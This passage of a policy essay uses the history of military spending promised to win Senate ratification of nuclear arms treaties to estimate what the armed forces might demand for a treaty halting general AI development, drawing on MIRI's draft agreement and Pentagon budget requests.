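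John Kerry, who would later manage New START on the Senate floor, called Bush's treaty with Russia "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". Most of Bush's critics were doves who wanted stronger verification but preferred a weak treaty to none. The administration answered that relations with Russia were good and that it had already committed $1 billion to help secure Russia's dismantled weapons. Kerry's verification amendment failed by 50 votes to 45, and the Senate approved the treaty in March 2003 with no opposing votes. Bush had not promised the Senate any new weapons in return.

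New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was lower than the Moscow Treaty's, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so by some counts its cuts were shallower. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council staff, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us", whereas senators did not believe that Obama had made the best deal available. Jeff Sessions, who opposed the treaty, made a similar argument, saying that people who wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively.

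Several things besides Obama's reputation had changed since 2003, and any of them could have raised the price. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators a reason to doubt its intentions whoever was president. New START contained its own inspection system, so senators had more text to examine. Republicans and Democrats were further apart, and the weapons factories were seven years older.

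The model therefore rests on two suggestive comparisons. In both, the hawk was a Republican and the dove a Democrat, so the evidence cannot separate a president's views from his party. Nunn is also an awkward case for the model, in which a president has to pay an endorser who is more hawkish than the pivotal senator. Kreps and colleagues estimate senators' positions from their votes on all subjects, and on that measure Nunn was slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. He was probably more hawkish on defence than on other issues, but if so, the measure is a poor test of the theory.

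### Leaders who do not face voters

A dove's disadvantage may depend on elections. In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien examines two cases in which an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Reagan and Begin needed their hawkish reputations to convince the public that peace was safe. Gorbachev and Sadat did not have to persuade voters, so they could act on their wish for an agreement.

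Some autocrats do answer to a group of senior officials. Goldfien argues that these officials do not need a hawk to tell them whether an agreement is wise, because they are usually well informed about foreign affairs and sometimes supply the leader's own information. If so, any Soviet generals who demanded new weapons in return for accepting a treaty would have been seeking compensation for what they would lose. Their consent would not have signaled to less informed people that the treaty was wise, as an American endorser's does.

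Goldfien also argues that foreign leaders prefer to negotiate with elected hawks, because hawks can win support at home. A high ratification premium is therefore also a problem for the other country. Brezhnev spent years negotiating SALT II with three American presidents, and the last could not get it through the Senate.

### The Joint Chiefs, Kyl and money without a treaty

Kreps and colleagues' model leaves out the Joint Chiefs because it deliberately covers only what presidents concede beyond what they need to win military support. This excludes much of what presidents promised. In 1963, 1972 and 1996, most of the compensation went to the armed services or the weapons laboratories. In 1979 the Joint Chiefs obtained the MX, and Nunn then asked for a larger defence budget. Kreps and colleagues say his request went beyond what the Chiefs wanted, though the Chiefs' official history records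 them recommending 5 per cent growth that year.

Its reasoning could be extended to the Joint Chiefs, who are well informed and generally hawkish. If they asked for more in exchange for endorsing a more dangerous treaty, senators could learn something about the treaty from their demands. The Chiefs seem to have done this in 1963, when they listed the test ban's disadvantages and asked for safeguards against most of them. Senators could not have learned much about SALT I from the Chiefs' demands in 1972. The Chiefs had put Trident and the B-1 in their force plan before Nixon signed it, and would probably have asked for both under almost any agreement.

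Kyl's decision is harder to explain. Officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010, and Obama added $4.1 billion to the modernisation plan after Kyl said it was too small. Kreps and colleagues report that Kyl then withdrew his support and that Obama took the same package to Corker, but do not say why the extra money failed to keep Kyl's support. Perhaps Kyl disliked the treaty so much, or saw so much advantage for his party in defeating it, that no affordable sum would have been enough.

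A simpler explanation is that none of the last three deals tied the payment to the treaty. In the model, the two take effect together or not at all, so an endorser who votes no gives up the payment. But Carter went ahead with the MX and a larger budget after giving up on SALT II, and Congress kept funding stewardship after the Senate rejected the test ban. New START came into force, and the government then spent less on the weapons complex than Obama had promised. Kyl could reasonably expect much of the money to arrive however he voted, so the offer gave him little reason to vote yes.

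Presidents had reasons not to tie the payments more tightly to the treaties. Nixon feared that linking them openly would start a fight, and Clinton and Obama could not credibly threaten to neglect the warheads.

The model also assumes that senators can see the price, but in practice they had trouble working it out. Carter's promise could be read as 3 or 5 per cent growth, and about three-quarters of Obama's $85 billion merely continued the existing budget. A busy senator could not easily have calculated what Nunn or Corker had obtained, let alone judged from the amount whether the treaty was safe. More likely, senators were reassured because a respected colleague had examined the treaty and decided to support it.

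An endorsement like Corker's is most informative if the payment benefits only the endorser. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that if the pivotal senator also gains, a president might be able to buy enough votes even for an unsafe treaty. Defence spending usually benefits many senators, and the modernisation plan pleased Republicans in general, not only the two from Tennessee. Some of the 13 Republicans who voted yes may have wanted the plan itself and given little weight to Corker's view of the treaty.

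### Bribe, insurance or cover

A compensation deal can work as a bribe, as insurance, or as cover for spending the government already intended. Which of these it is affects how much of the spending counts as a cost of the treaty.

Insurance spending reduces a risk that the treaty creates. The 1963 safeguards fit this description best, because readiness to resume atmospheric tests protected against a sudden Soviet breakout. Stewardship also fits, because it replaced some of the knowledge that the laboratories would lose under a complete test ban. Supporters of a treaty should count this kind of spending as a real cost and subtract it from the treaty's benefits.

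If the promised spending was already planned and served only as political cover, the treaty added almost nothing to military spending. This seems true of much of the spending promised for SALT I, because Nixon had already funded a faster schedule for Trident in January 1972. It also seems true of Obama's first increase for the nuclear weapons complex, which he requested two months before he signed New START. But a planned programme may still need help in Congress, as Trident did in 1973.

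"Bribe" is the harshest of the three words, and nobody in these cases took money personally. It fits best where the spending did little to reduce the treaty's own risks and the president would not otherwise have approved it. Carter's budget increase comes closest. Nunn made it a condition of his vote in July 1979. Carter publicly resisted, gave way in part in October and announced the main increase only in December. Several of the programmes it paid for had little to do with SALT II. Nunn would have said that the treaty simply gave him the opportunity to correct years of neglect.

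It is hard to tell a bribe from insurance by looking at what the money bought, because an endorser has good reason to ask for something that sounds like prudent defence. The timing of the decision to spend is more useful. The treaty probably caused the spending if a president had refused it and then gave way during the ratification debate, but probably did not if the programme was in the budget before anyone demanded it.

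Officials can also defend the same weapons as leverage over a rival. In March 2026, with no treaty before the Senate, the State Department's head of arms control told senators that continued modernisation, including 150 new B-21 bombers, would prod China into talks (ExchangeMonitor, *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"*, 2026). Governments have justified new nuclear weapons in exchange for ratifying a treaty, as protection in case a treaty fails and as a way to get one, so the reason they give at the time is weak evidence of why they bought the weapons.

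### A sceptic's view of permitted programmes

In the model, a treaty increases spending on the weapons it does not limit. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, thinks that treaties usually have the opposite effect. She argues that the services avoid spending scarce money on research into banned weapons, and that Congress is reluctant to fund even permitted research that might violate the "spirit" of an agreement. Her example is the ABM Treaty, which covered defences against long-range missiles but also came to restrict work on defences against shorter-range ones. She also complains that successive administrations did not speed up nuclear modernisation after New START.

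Some of the earlier cases support her. Congress never paid for the Washington missile-defence site that SALT I allowed, and Kissinger recalled senators objecting that new weapons would endanger the next round of talks. Stewardship is a counterexample, since Congress usually gave it slightly more than the president requested. The effect probably depends on whether a programme has strong supporters. The Navy backed Trident and the laboratory directors backed stewardship, but hardly anyone backed the Washington site.

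Dodge also disputes that an endorser can know that a treaty is safe. She argues that authoritarian governments break agreements whenever it suits them, and that democracies are slow to admit the violations and even slower to respond. If she is right, senators can infer from a low price only that the endorser is optimistic. Conditions can also change after the vote. Russia cooperated with New START's inspections for years before it suspended the treaty in 2023, and no endorser in 2010 could have known that it would.

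Her main remedy is a "red team", a group of officials who would look for wishful thinking in every American negotiation. The group could give senators some of the expert judgement they now get from an endorser, but it would have no vote to trade. She also wants Congress to demand, before it approves a treaty, a list of likely violations and the consequences that would follow each. She concedes that the list could not bind later governments, the same weakness that led Kyl to complain about Obama's budget in 2012.

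Dodge believes that doing without arms control could strengthen the case for new weapons. Scowcroft and Garn had argued the reverse in 2010, warning that if Republicans rejected New START, Democrats might stop paying for modernisation. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). The government's latest strategy document still promises to "modernize and adapt our nuclear forces", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

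So far the spending has not needed a treaty to sustain it. Scowcroft and Garn may still have been right about 2010, when the main programmes had barely started and Democrats controlled the Senate. By 2026 the government had awarded the contracts and begun construction, and those commitments had gained supporters of their own.

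## Whether an AI treaty would need such a deal and what the military would ask for

No treaty restricting general AI is before the Senate, so any estimate of the military spending needed to ratify such a treaty is an inference from the nuclear cases and the Pentagon's current budget requests. But researchers have published proposals detailed enough to suggest which military programmes a treaty might stop and which it would leave alone.

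### What the proposals would ban and permit

A narrow AI system does one job, such as recognising vehicles in aerial photographs or steering a drone after it loses its radio link. A general AI system can do many kinds of intellectual work, so the same model might write software, summarise intercepted messages and plan a supply route. The distinction is blurry because engineers often adapt a general model to a single task. Treaty proposals usually focus on general AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task.

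*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed draft of an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

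Their main limits apply to training, in which computer chips process large amounts of data to produce a model. They measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They also limit how many chips anyone may keep together outside monitored buildings, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. The entries in the last column below are inferences.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft | Probable effect on armed forces |
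|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | No new large general models for defence or intelligence |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Inspectors learn about the larger narrow projects |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed freely | Many recognition and guidance models continue |
| Running existing models | Allowed | General models stay in use but barely improve |
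| Keeping more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together | Only in monitored facilities | Inspectors need access to military data centres |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned | Some military research ends |

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the draft would allow. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle reach it in about three hours.

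The main text of the draft contains no exemption for armed forces, but it allows "safe, application-specific AI activities" and gives self-driving cars as its example. A drone that recognises tanks is as application-specific as a car that recognises pedestrians, so a defence ministry could argue that the exception covers both. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon can count as safe.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), he wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than humans. In the summary on the essay's website, he cites existing limits on nuclear technology and space weapons as precedents. A targeting system that outperformed any human gunner but could do nothing else would probably remain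 legal under his definition.

Aguirre's limits would hold AI's general capability at about the human level, which seems looser than MIRI's. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter, he recommends building many other forms of AI and expects the limits to leave room for "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry". But he wants that industry to serve human well-being "rather than the raw pursuit of power", and few generals would describe their own programmes that way.

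Both proposals would therefore leave armed forces a good deal of narrow AI. Neither aims to compensate them, and the nuclear treaties didn't either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to the draft's fifteen articles, describes the draft as only an example of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

### What the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund

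The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to show autonomous systems as a separate category. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives the total as $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. Human operators steer some of these machines remotely. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, shows how scattered the money was, so any total for military AI depends on what the person counting includes.

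The request for fiscal 2027 was far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in a package of one-time funding:

| Item | Billions |
|---|---|
| Drones, defences against drones, and their logistics | $53.6 |
| Government-owned AI computing | $46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", with classified details | $2.4 |
| AI projects for cyber operations, intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance | $0.5 |
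| Total | $102.5 |

That was about 7 per cent of the department's total request of $1,450 billion. The previous year's $13.4 billion was 1.4 per cent of a total request that MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported as $961.6 billion. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the earlier one left out general AI computing. A different count could give a higher figure for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk puts AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion for computing, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts drones and defences against them at $75 billion. If those two categories do not overlap, they come to about $133 billion.

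Most of the drone money was for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which took over a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. Its funding would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The Pentagon was counting on Republicans to pass the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget bills by simple majority. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the whole reconciliation request was $350 billion.

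Congress had not provided that money by early December 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Donald Trump was still pressing for it, but Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026) describes the full request as a long shot, with Democrats due to take over Congress in January. The Senate's regular spending bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the working group, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

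The gap between these requests and the Senate's bill helps predict what the military would ask for in a treaty debate. Like Trident in 1972, drones and AI computing are already in the military's plans but still need votes in Congress.

### Why the price could be high

The Pentagon plans to rely on general AI as well as narrow systems. The $46 billion would pay for a "strategic training core", regional computing centres beside military commands abroad, and containers of computing equipment that troops could move around a battlefield. Under MIRI's draft, the training core could not produce a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). The request also includes money for AI to help write intelligence reports and support cyber operations, two jobs that suit general models. Budget requests are better evidence of what the Pentagon intends than of what its units already use.

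Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to care about an AI treaty. General models can find flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders, and they have begun to affect cryptography. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A treaty would leave the NSA with its existing general models while a rival that cheated could acquire better ones. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs judged that cheating would probably gain little, but their successors might judge an AI treaty differently.

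Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect than an atmospheric nuclear explosion. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are running an old model or training a new one. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The MIRI draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Scher and colleagues admit that this could leak sensitive information.

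Intelligence agencies would probably resist foreign inspectors at least as strongly as the Navy resisted inspections for cruise missiles, especially if the inspectors worked for a coalition that China helped to lead. The movable containers would be the hardest part because they would be about as easy to hide as the missiles.

The United States would also give up part of an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. A joint halt that let each country keep running its existing models might preserve some of that lead for a while, but the Joint Chiefs would probably not accept this as full compensation.

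Democrats won at least a 51–49 Senate majority in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). If every senator voted, a Democratic president whose party held 51 seats would need 16 Republican votes to approve a treaty, compared with the nine Obama needed in 2010. A Republican president with 49 seats would need 18 Democratic votes. These numbers are only illustrative, because negotiations would take time and the next president takes office in 2029, after another Senate election.

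### Why it could be low

Private companies, not the military, build the leading general AI models, and much of the Pentagon's planned computing network does not exist yet. In 1963, by contrast, nuclear weapons were already central to American defence, and government laboratories had spent two decades designing them. A ban would disappoint the officials who want the computing network, but they have fewer jobs, buildings and careers to defend than the weapons laboratories had. That difference could shrink if Congress pays for a strategic training core, because the people who run it will have more to lose from a treaty in five years than they have now.

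Some officers may not want general AI at all. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage it. A commander who agreed could reasonably want to ban such a system, while another might conclude that the United States had to have it first. Chemical weapons are a more encouraging comparison for a treaty's supporters, since the armed forces had little use for them and the Senate approved the ban without a spending programme as large as those promised for nuclear treaties.

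A treaty that exempted narrow AI would already give the military its most valuable concession. Drones and their supporting equipment made up more than half of the $102.5 billion request, and the services can get much of what they want from AI without general-purpose language models. Nixon similarly limited what the military wanted in return for SALT I by leaving MIRVs and bombers out of the agreement.

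Public opinion might matter more for an AI treaty than it did for nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Signatures are weaker evidence than a poll, since only supporters sign. But most Americans had heard little about New START when the Senate voted on it in 2010, and AI affects many more of them directly. If voters wanted slower development, a senator who opposed a treaty would have to explain that vote to them, and citing the Joint Chiefs' objections might not be enough.

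A hawkish president could also sign the treaty. George W. Bush did not promise new weapons in return for approval of his 2002 treaty with Russia. The Trump administration has shown some willingness to restrain AI developers: a White House body called the SI Force gave them until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. However, controlling companies is very different from limiting the Pentagon. If Trump did sign a treaty, he could offer the Joint Chiefs programmes from his own budget, as Nixon did with Trident.

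An agreement might also avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress could approve it by joint resolution, as it did the SALT I Interim Agreement, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate first. It is uncertain whether the 1961 arms-control law would apply to limits on civilian training runs, but limits on military ones would probably require either a treaty or legislation. Congress would have to pass laws to control private companies in any case. A joint resolution would reduce the number of senators a president had to win over, but as SALT I showed, it would not stop the Joint Chiefs from asking for military spending in return for their support.

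### Where the votes lie

Bills to regulate AI companies give some idea of how members of Congress might divide. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

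The three main proposals as of 4 December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Another of the three, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and two Democrats first outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

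A few Republicans are evidently willing to regulate AI companies. This is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because House members don't vote on treaties and the bills concern commercial developers. Senators have not yet had to choose, in a roll-call vote, between limiting general AI and giving the Pentagon what it wants. Any endorser of a treaty would more likely come from the armed services or intelligence committees than from the sponsors of these bills.

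### Whether AI companies would ask for something too

The government owned and funded the weapons laboratories in the nuclear cases. A treaty on general AI would damage the main business of large private companies, which could lobby senators directly. These companies would be a largely new kind of claimant, although the chemical industry had lobbied for the chemical weapons ban.

Anthropic has already tried to influence the terms of regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another of the three main proposals, and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim is a critic of the bill, but his account shows a company bargaining over limits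 much milder than those a treaty would impose.

If a treaty were likely to pass, companies could ask the government to compensate them by buying computing equipment they could no longer use for training, giving them contracts for narrow military systems, or protecting them from lawsuits. Contracts would be the easiest to fit into a defence package, and would make the companies and the armed services allies in asking for more. Chipmakers would have similar interests.

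Some company leaders have publicly described advanced AI as a danger to civilisation. Scher and colleagues argue that companies are in a race that none can safely quit on its own, and a treaty that also stopped their competitors could solve that problem. A company that believed this might accept less compensation, or none.

Company scientists could also reassure senators, much as the laboratory directors did over the test ban. By the reasoning of Kreps and colleagues, the scientists' support would be persuasive if the treaty hurt their company's business, because they would have little reason to endorse a bad one. But if the company also received a generous contract, senators would have to work out whether it supported the treaty because the treaty was safe or because it expected to profit from the permitted work.

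### The 1963 safeguards applied to AI

The Joint Chiefs' four safeguards translate fairly directly to an AI treaty. The AI versions below are inferences, and no military body has proposed them as a package.

| 1963 safeguard | Possible AI equivalent | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Vigorous underground testing | Vigorous development of permitted narrow AI | Drones, target recognition, missile defence and logistics |
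| B. Modern laboratories that keep their scientists | Government AI laboratories that retain researchers | Salaries, safety research and permitted experiments |
| C. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | Readiness to resume training general AI | Data centres, stored models and training software, and staff exercises |
| D. Better detection of foreign tests | Better monitoring of rivals' chips and data centres | Intelligence, inspection equipment and analysts |

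Safeguard A would probably cost the most, because drones and other weapons need factories as well as software. It would also be the easiest to defend in Congress, because the services already want the programmes and each could receive a share.

The cost of Safeguard B would depend on how many people the government tried to keep. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including equipment, retaining 2,000 would cost $2 billion a year and retaining 20,000 would cost $20 billion. The government would also have to find these researchers useful work that the treaty allowed. MIRI's draft would forbid much of their current work, whereas weapons scientists could keep testing underground after 1963.

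Safeguard C would differ most from the original. If an AI treaty left data centres standing, most of the equipment needed to resume training would already be in place at no extra cost, because the chips that run existing models can also train new ones. But there would then be little warning of a breakout. Scher and colleagues note that decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them could make a violator's preparations take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

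A military demand for readiness would make it harder to choose the safer option later. Other governments would probably want the same readiness, and none could easily tell another's exercises from preparations to leave the treaty. This was less of a problem with the test ban because Soviet leaders would have seen the first American atmospheric explosion, and one test would not have changed the military balance by itself, whereas a single successful AI training run might.

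Safeguard D is the safeguard most plausibly described as insurance. The MIRI draft calls for locating chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and government intelligence. In a separate essay, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter countries that stayed outside. The United States would want much of this capability even without a domestic bargain, so the cost of that part is a cost of the treaty rather than of the bargain.

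The military might also ask for a version of Clinton's safeguard on withdrawing from the test ban. The NSA and Cyber Command would have to certify each year that the AI allowed under the treaty was good enough to protect American networks. If they could not, the president would have to prepare to withdraw. Agencies that wanted better general models would then help decide whether the treaty survived.

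The Joint Chiefs might also ask for things that cost no money. They could resist further restrictions, as they did after SALT I, by asking for a guarantee that permitted narrow AI would stay permitted. Such a guarantee could matter because MIRI's training limits can change after the agreement takes effect. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given capability, in the past by about a factor of three a year, according to Scher and colleagues. Their research ban is meant to slow this, but if it failed, negotiators might have to lower the limits far enough to restrict narrow military projects.

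### What Nunn's demand would cost today

Sam Nunn's demand in 1979 amounted to one or two extra percentage points of real growth in the defence budget each year. To apply this today, suppose that defence funding would otherwise only keep pace with inflation, starting from the $1,072.7 billion for fiscal 2027 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. One extra point a year would raise funding to $1,083.4 billion (1,072.7 × 1.01) in the first year, which is $10.7 billion more than it would otherwise be. In the second year it would be $1,094.3 billion (1,072.7 × 1.01²), or $21.6 billion more, and the gap would keep growing after that.

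| Fiscal year | One extra point (billions) | Two extra points (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $10.7 | $21.5 |
| 2029 | $21.6 | $43.3 |
| 2030 | $32.5 | $65.7 |
| 2031 | $43.6 | $88.4 |
| 2032 | $54.7 | $111.6 |
| Five-year total | $163.1 | $330.5 |

The totals are in 2027 prices and equal about 3 to 6 per cent of the defence budget over those years, compared with roughly 4 per cent for Carter's promise. Over five years, one extra percentage point would cost about 1.6 times as much as the AI and autonomy package in the fiscal 2027 request. But Nunn's demand covered all defence spending, and much of the money in a modern version would go to ships, missiles and pay.

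The other cases give much lower figures. Laird's request for SALT I was about 0.2 per cent of one year's budget, which would be around $2 billion today. If the Joint Chiefs wanted only the part of the drone working group's $54.6 billion request that the Senate's bill leaves out, the price would be about $50 billion. The estimates therefore run from about $2 billion to $330 billion, a range too wide to be a forecast.

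The uncertainty comes partly from the size of the budget. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall 2026) reports that, after the midterm elections, the Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a cap of $1 trillion. Over five years, Nunn's extra percentage points of growth would cost $152–308 billion from that base, and $220–447 billion from the $1,450 billion that the Pentagon requested. The assumed rate of normal growth matters less. If the budget would have grown by 3 per cent a year anyway, as in Nunn's day, the extra points would cost $177–358 billion on the Senate's base.

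A larger uncertainty is how much of the money Congress would have provided without a treaty. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its bill as the largest annual investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation, and still wants "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". Senators with that view would probably ask for more money with or without a treaty. They would also want it in the regular budget. The committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it.

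The amount of spending promised would also depend on which president signed the treaty and how long its restrictions lasted. A hawkish president might only have to promise programmes already in the budget, while a dovish one might face the full demand. Nunn asked for a five-year commitment, but the halt MIRI proposes could last for decades. An extra percentage point of growth a year for five years would leave the annual defence budget about $55 billion higher than it would otherwise have been, even if growth returned to normal in 2033.

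## What the added military AI spending would cause

The effects of a compensation deal for AI, like its price, have to be inferred largely from the nuclear cases. The main difference is that added military AI spending could make it easier to cheat on the treaty, because a data centre that trains vision systems for drones can also train a general model. Building more Trident submarines did not make it easier to cheat on the ABM Treaty, since nobody could turn a submarine into a missile-defence site.

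### What a narrow system shares with a general one

A narrow recognition system usually learns from labelled examples. People label thousands of photographs as showing a tank, a lorry or a bus, and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Developers of general models begin with self-supervision, in which the answers come from the data itself. For example, the program hides part of a text and adjusts the weights until the model can predict what is missing. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can use enormous and varied amounts of it. A model that can fill gaps in physics lessons, court judgments and computer code has learned something about all three. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats most other common features of general models, such as their billions of weights,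 as results of this training or as current design habits.

The equipment and people behind the two kinds of system overlap more than the finished products do. The judgements in this table are inferences.

| Part of a narrow military programme | Value for training a general model |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chips, power, cooling and networks | High, and available at once |
| Engineers and software for large training runs | High |
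| Unlabelled archives of video, intercepts and documents | Possibly high |
| New training methods | Varies, and hard to know in advance |
| Small chips inside drones | Low, because they are weak and hard to link together |
| Labelled photographs of vehicles | Low |
| Weights of a finished target recogniser | Low |

The effect on new AI methods is the hardest to judge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two general language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A modest permitted laboratory could therefore make discoveries that help general AI, and even one can matter. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate that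 Scher and colleagues quote. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers need a large cluster of chips to learn which ideas are worth pursuing, and a compensation deal might give them one.

Some permitted systems would also start from general models, because training an existing language model a little further on military documents is often cheaper than building a narrow tool from scratch. The MIRI draft allows this further training up to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. Negotiators would have to decide whether repeated small additions to one model count as a single run. If each addition counted separately, an armed service could improve a general model step by step without exceeding the limit.

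Definitions cause a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose, because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. By that standard, a military model that handled radar, sonar and video might count as general-purpose even if it were used only to find targets.

### How permitted spending could weaken the ban

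A compensation deal could unintentionally make it easier to cheat on the treaty. Congress might fund a data centre for drones and logistics, and the engineers who ran it would know how to train much larger models. A readiness programme modelled on Safeguard C would maintain that expertise deliberately.

A government that already had 100,000 H100s could save months by skipping the construction of a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Running at half their maximum speed, the H100s would need about 23 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft.

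AI systems that can do AI research would shorten breakout further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that once such systems exist, breakout could be very quick even with limited computing power. Governments might have to delete the systems and go back to weaker ones, and proving that they had would be difficult. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A readiness programme that stored those models would keep them available to do AI research at short notice.

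The nearest historical evidence is more reassuring, since the United States rehearsed atmospheric tests for years after 1963 without carrying one out. Defenders of a military AI programme could also argue that the danger exists without it, because MIRI's draft would leave private data centres in place. If so, military spending would add to the danger mainly where it paid for chips that inspectors checked less often, or for staff who practised restarting.

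### How Beijing might react

Moscow seems not to have objected to the spending promised for SALT II and New START. Kreps and colleagues suggest this may be because both sides understood that arms control pushes military effort into areas a treaty doesn't cover. But they add that a rival that could insist on a cap on permitted activities could prevent some bargains.

Moscow had little reason to worry about the spending promised in exchange for ratification. Ships for the Persian Gulf and a new plutonium building at Los Alamos did not help the United States exceed its limits on missile launchers, and Soviet or Russian satellites could count the launchers. Beijing would have more reason to object to new military data centres, because the chips inside could be used secretly for work the treaty forbids.

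*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that arms control is hardest when two conditions coincide. The first is that the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one, so inspectors need close access. The second is that the technology is part of so many other systems that close access would reveal unrelated secrets. The Reagan administration gave both reasons in 1984 for rejecting a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. Nuclear technology met only the first condition. Governments accepted intrusive inspections of reactors partly because the inspections revealed little about the rest of their armed forces.

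Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to meet both conditions and conclude that attempts to control it will fail. Their argument applies best to limits on military uses, which inspectors could check only by examining the software. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips. But a compensation deal would make the second condition worse, because each new weapon that depended on a military data centre would give foreign inspectors more to learn there and the Pentagon another reason to keep them out.

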